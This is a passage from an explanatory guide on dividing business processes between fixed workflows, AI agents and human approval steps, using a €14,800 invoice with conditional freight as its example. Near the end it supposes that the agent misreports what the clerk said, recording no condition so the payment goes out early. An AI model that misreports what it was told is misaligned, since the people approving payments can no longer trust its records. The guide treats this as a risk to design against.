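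| Remote biometric identification | Confirmation by two people from December 2027, with exceptions | A specialist's review of doubtful matches |

Regulated firms may still prefer a fixed human step even where the law requires only that a person be able to intervene, because the task's history then proves that somebody made the decision. If a person could have stopped an agent but never did, there may be no record that anyone was paying attention. A record of approvals does not prove that oversight was effective, so a firm that relies on one should also measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

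### Designing the invoice process

For each point in a process, a designer can ask four questions:

1. Can the designer foresee that this point will arise?
2. Can the designer list the possible answers?
3. Can somebody undo the action that follows?
4. Who has the missing knowledge?

The first two determine whether the point belongs in a workflow or with an agent.

| | The answers can be listed | The answers cannot be listed |
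|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | A fixed step with fixed outcomes | A fixed step with a free-text reply, which an agent interprets |
| **Not foreseeable** | A question from the agent, with options it writes for this case | An investigation by the agent, which people can correct at any time |

The third question determines whether the action needs a gate, and the fourth determines where the answer should come from. If a database has the answer, the software should look it up instead of asking somebody. If only one person knows, the software should ask that person, who may not be the one with the authority to approve the payment.

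Applied to the €14,800 invoice, the questions give this design:

| Point | Foreseeable? | Answers listable? | Can the firm undo it? | Who knows? | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice match the order? | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo | Accounts system | Ordinary code |
| Why is it €2,400 too high? | Only that mismatches occur | No | Nothing to undo | The clerk | Agentic task, with a question to the clerk |
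| Does "after delivery" cover the whole invoice? | No | Yes, once the clerk has said it | Nothing to undo | The clerk | Agent's question with two options |
| Have the goods arrived? | Yes | Yes: all, some or none | Nothing to undo | Warehouse system | Automatic check that waits for the record |
| May the firm pay? | Yes | Yes | Not after the payment settles | The manager has the authority | Fixed human step |
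| Make the payment | Yes | Yes | Not after it settles | Accounts system | Fixed process with final checks |
| Tell the supplier | Yes | No | Only with a second email | The records of the case | Email drafted by the agent |
| Has somebody noticed a mistake? | Not when or what | No | Depends on the stage | Anyone involved | Open channel for corrections, with a way to hold the payment |

A workflow runs the overall process. It finds the mismatch and starts the agentic task. The agent finds no explanation in the order, so it asks the clerk, who replies that the difference is agreed freight, payable only after delivery. The agent asks whether to hold the whole invoice or only the freight, and the clerk chooses the whole invoice. The agent then records the amount €14,800 and the condition "delivery", and the workflow waits for the warehouse.

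The manager's approval comes after the delivery check, so the manager can see the delivery record and the approval is less likely to be outdated when the money goes out. The payment process still checks that the invoice is unpaid and that the supplier and amount match what the manager approved.

The same design can handle cases that nobody planned for. If only 40 of the 50 chairs arrive, the workflow returns the invoice to the agent, which can ask the clerk what to do. If the firm agreed to pay only half the freight, the agent records €13,600 instead of €14,800, without a designer having to add a button for that case.

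The agent can still misreport what the clerk said. If it records the condition as "none", the workflow will not wait for delivery, and only the manager can prevent an early payment. The approval form should therefore show the clerk's exact words next to the agent's entry, and the delivery record or a warning that there isn't one.

Whether the agent is worth using depends on how often it is wrong. In the earlier example, the firm sent 80 invoices a day to a person, at €4 per review. Suppose the agent settles 50 of them without human help, which saves €200 a day. If each wrong settlement costs €100, the saving disappears once the agent gets two of the 50 wrong, or 4%. This ignores the cost of running the agent and assumes a human reviewer would make no mistakes.

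The division between workflow and agent can change with experience. If the agent reports "agreed freight, payable after delivery" for dozens of invoices, the designer can now foresee the case and list its possible answers. The designer can then add a fixed branch for it and leave rarer problems to the agent.
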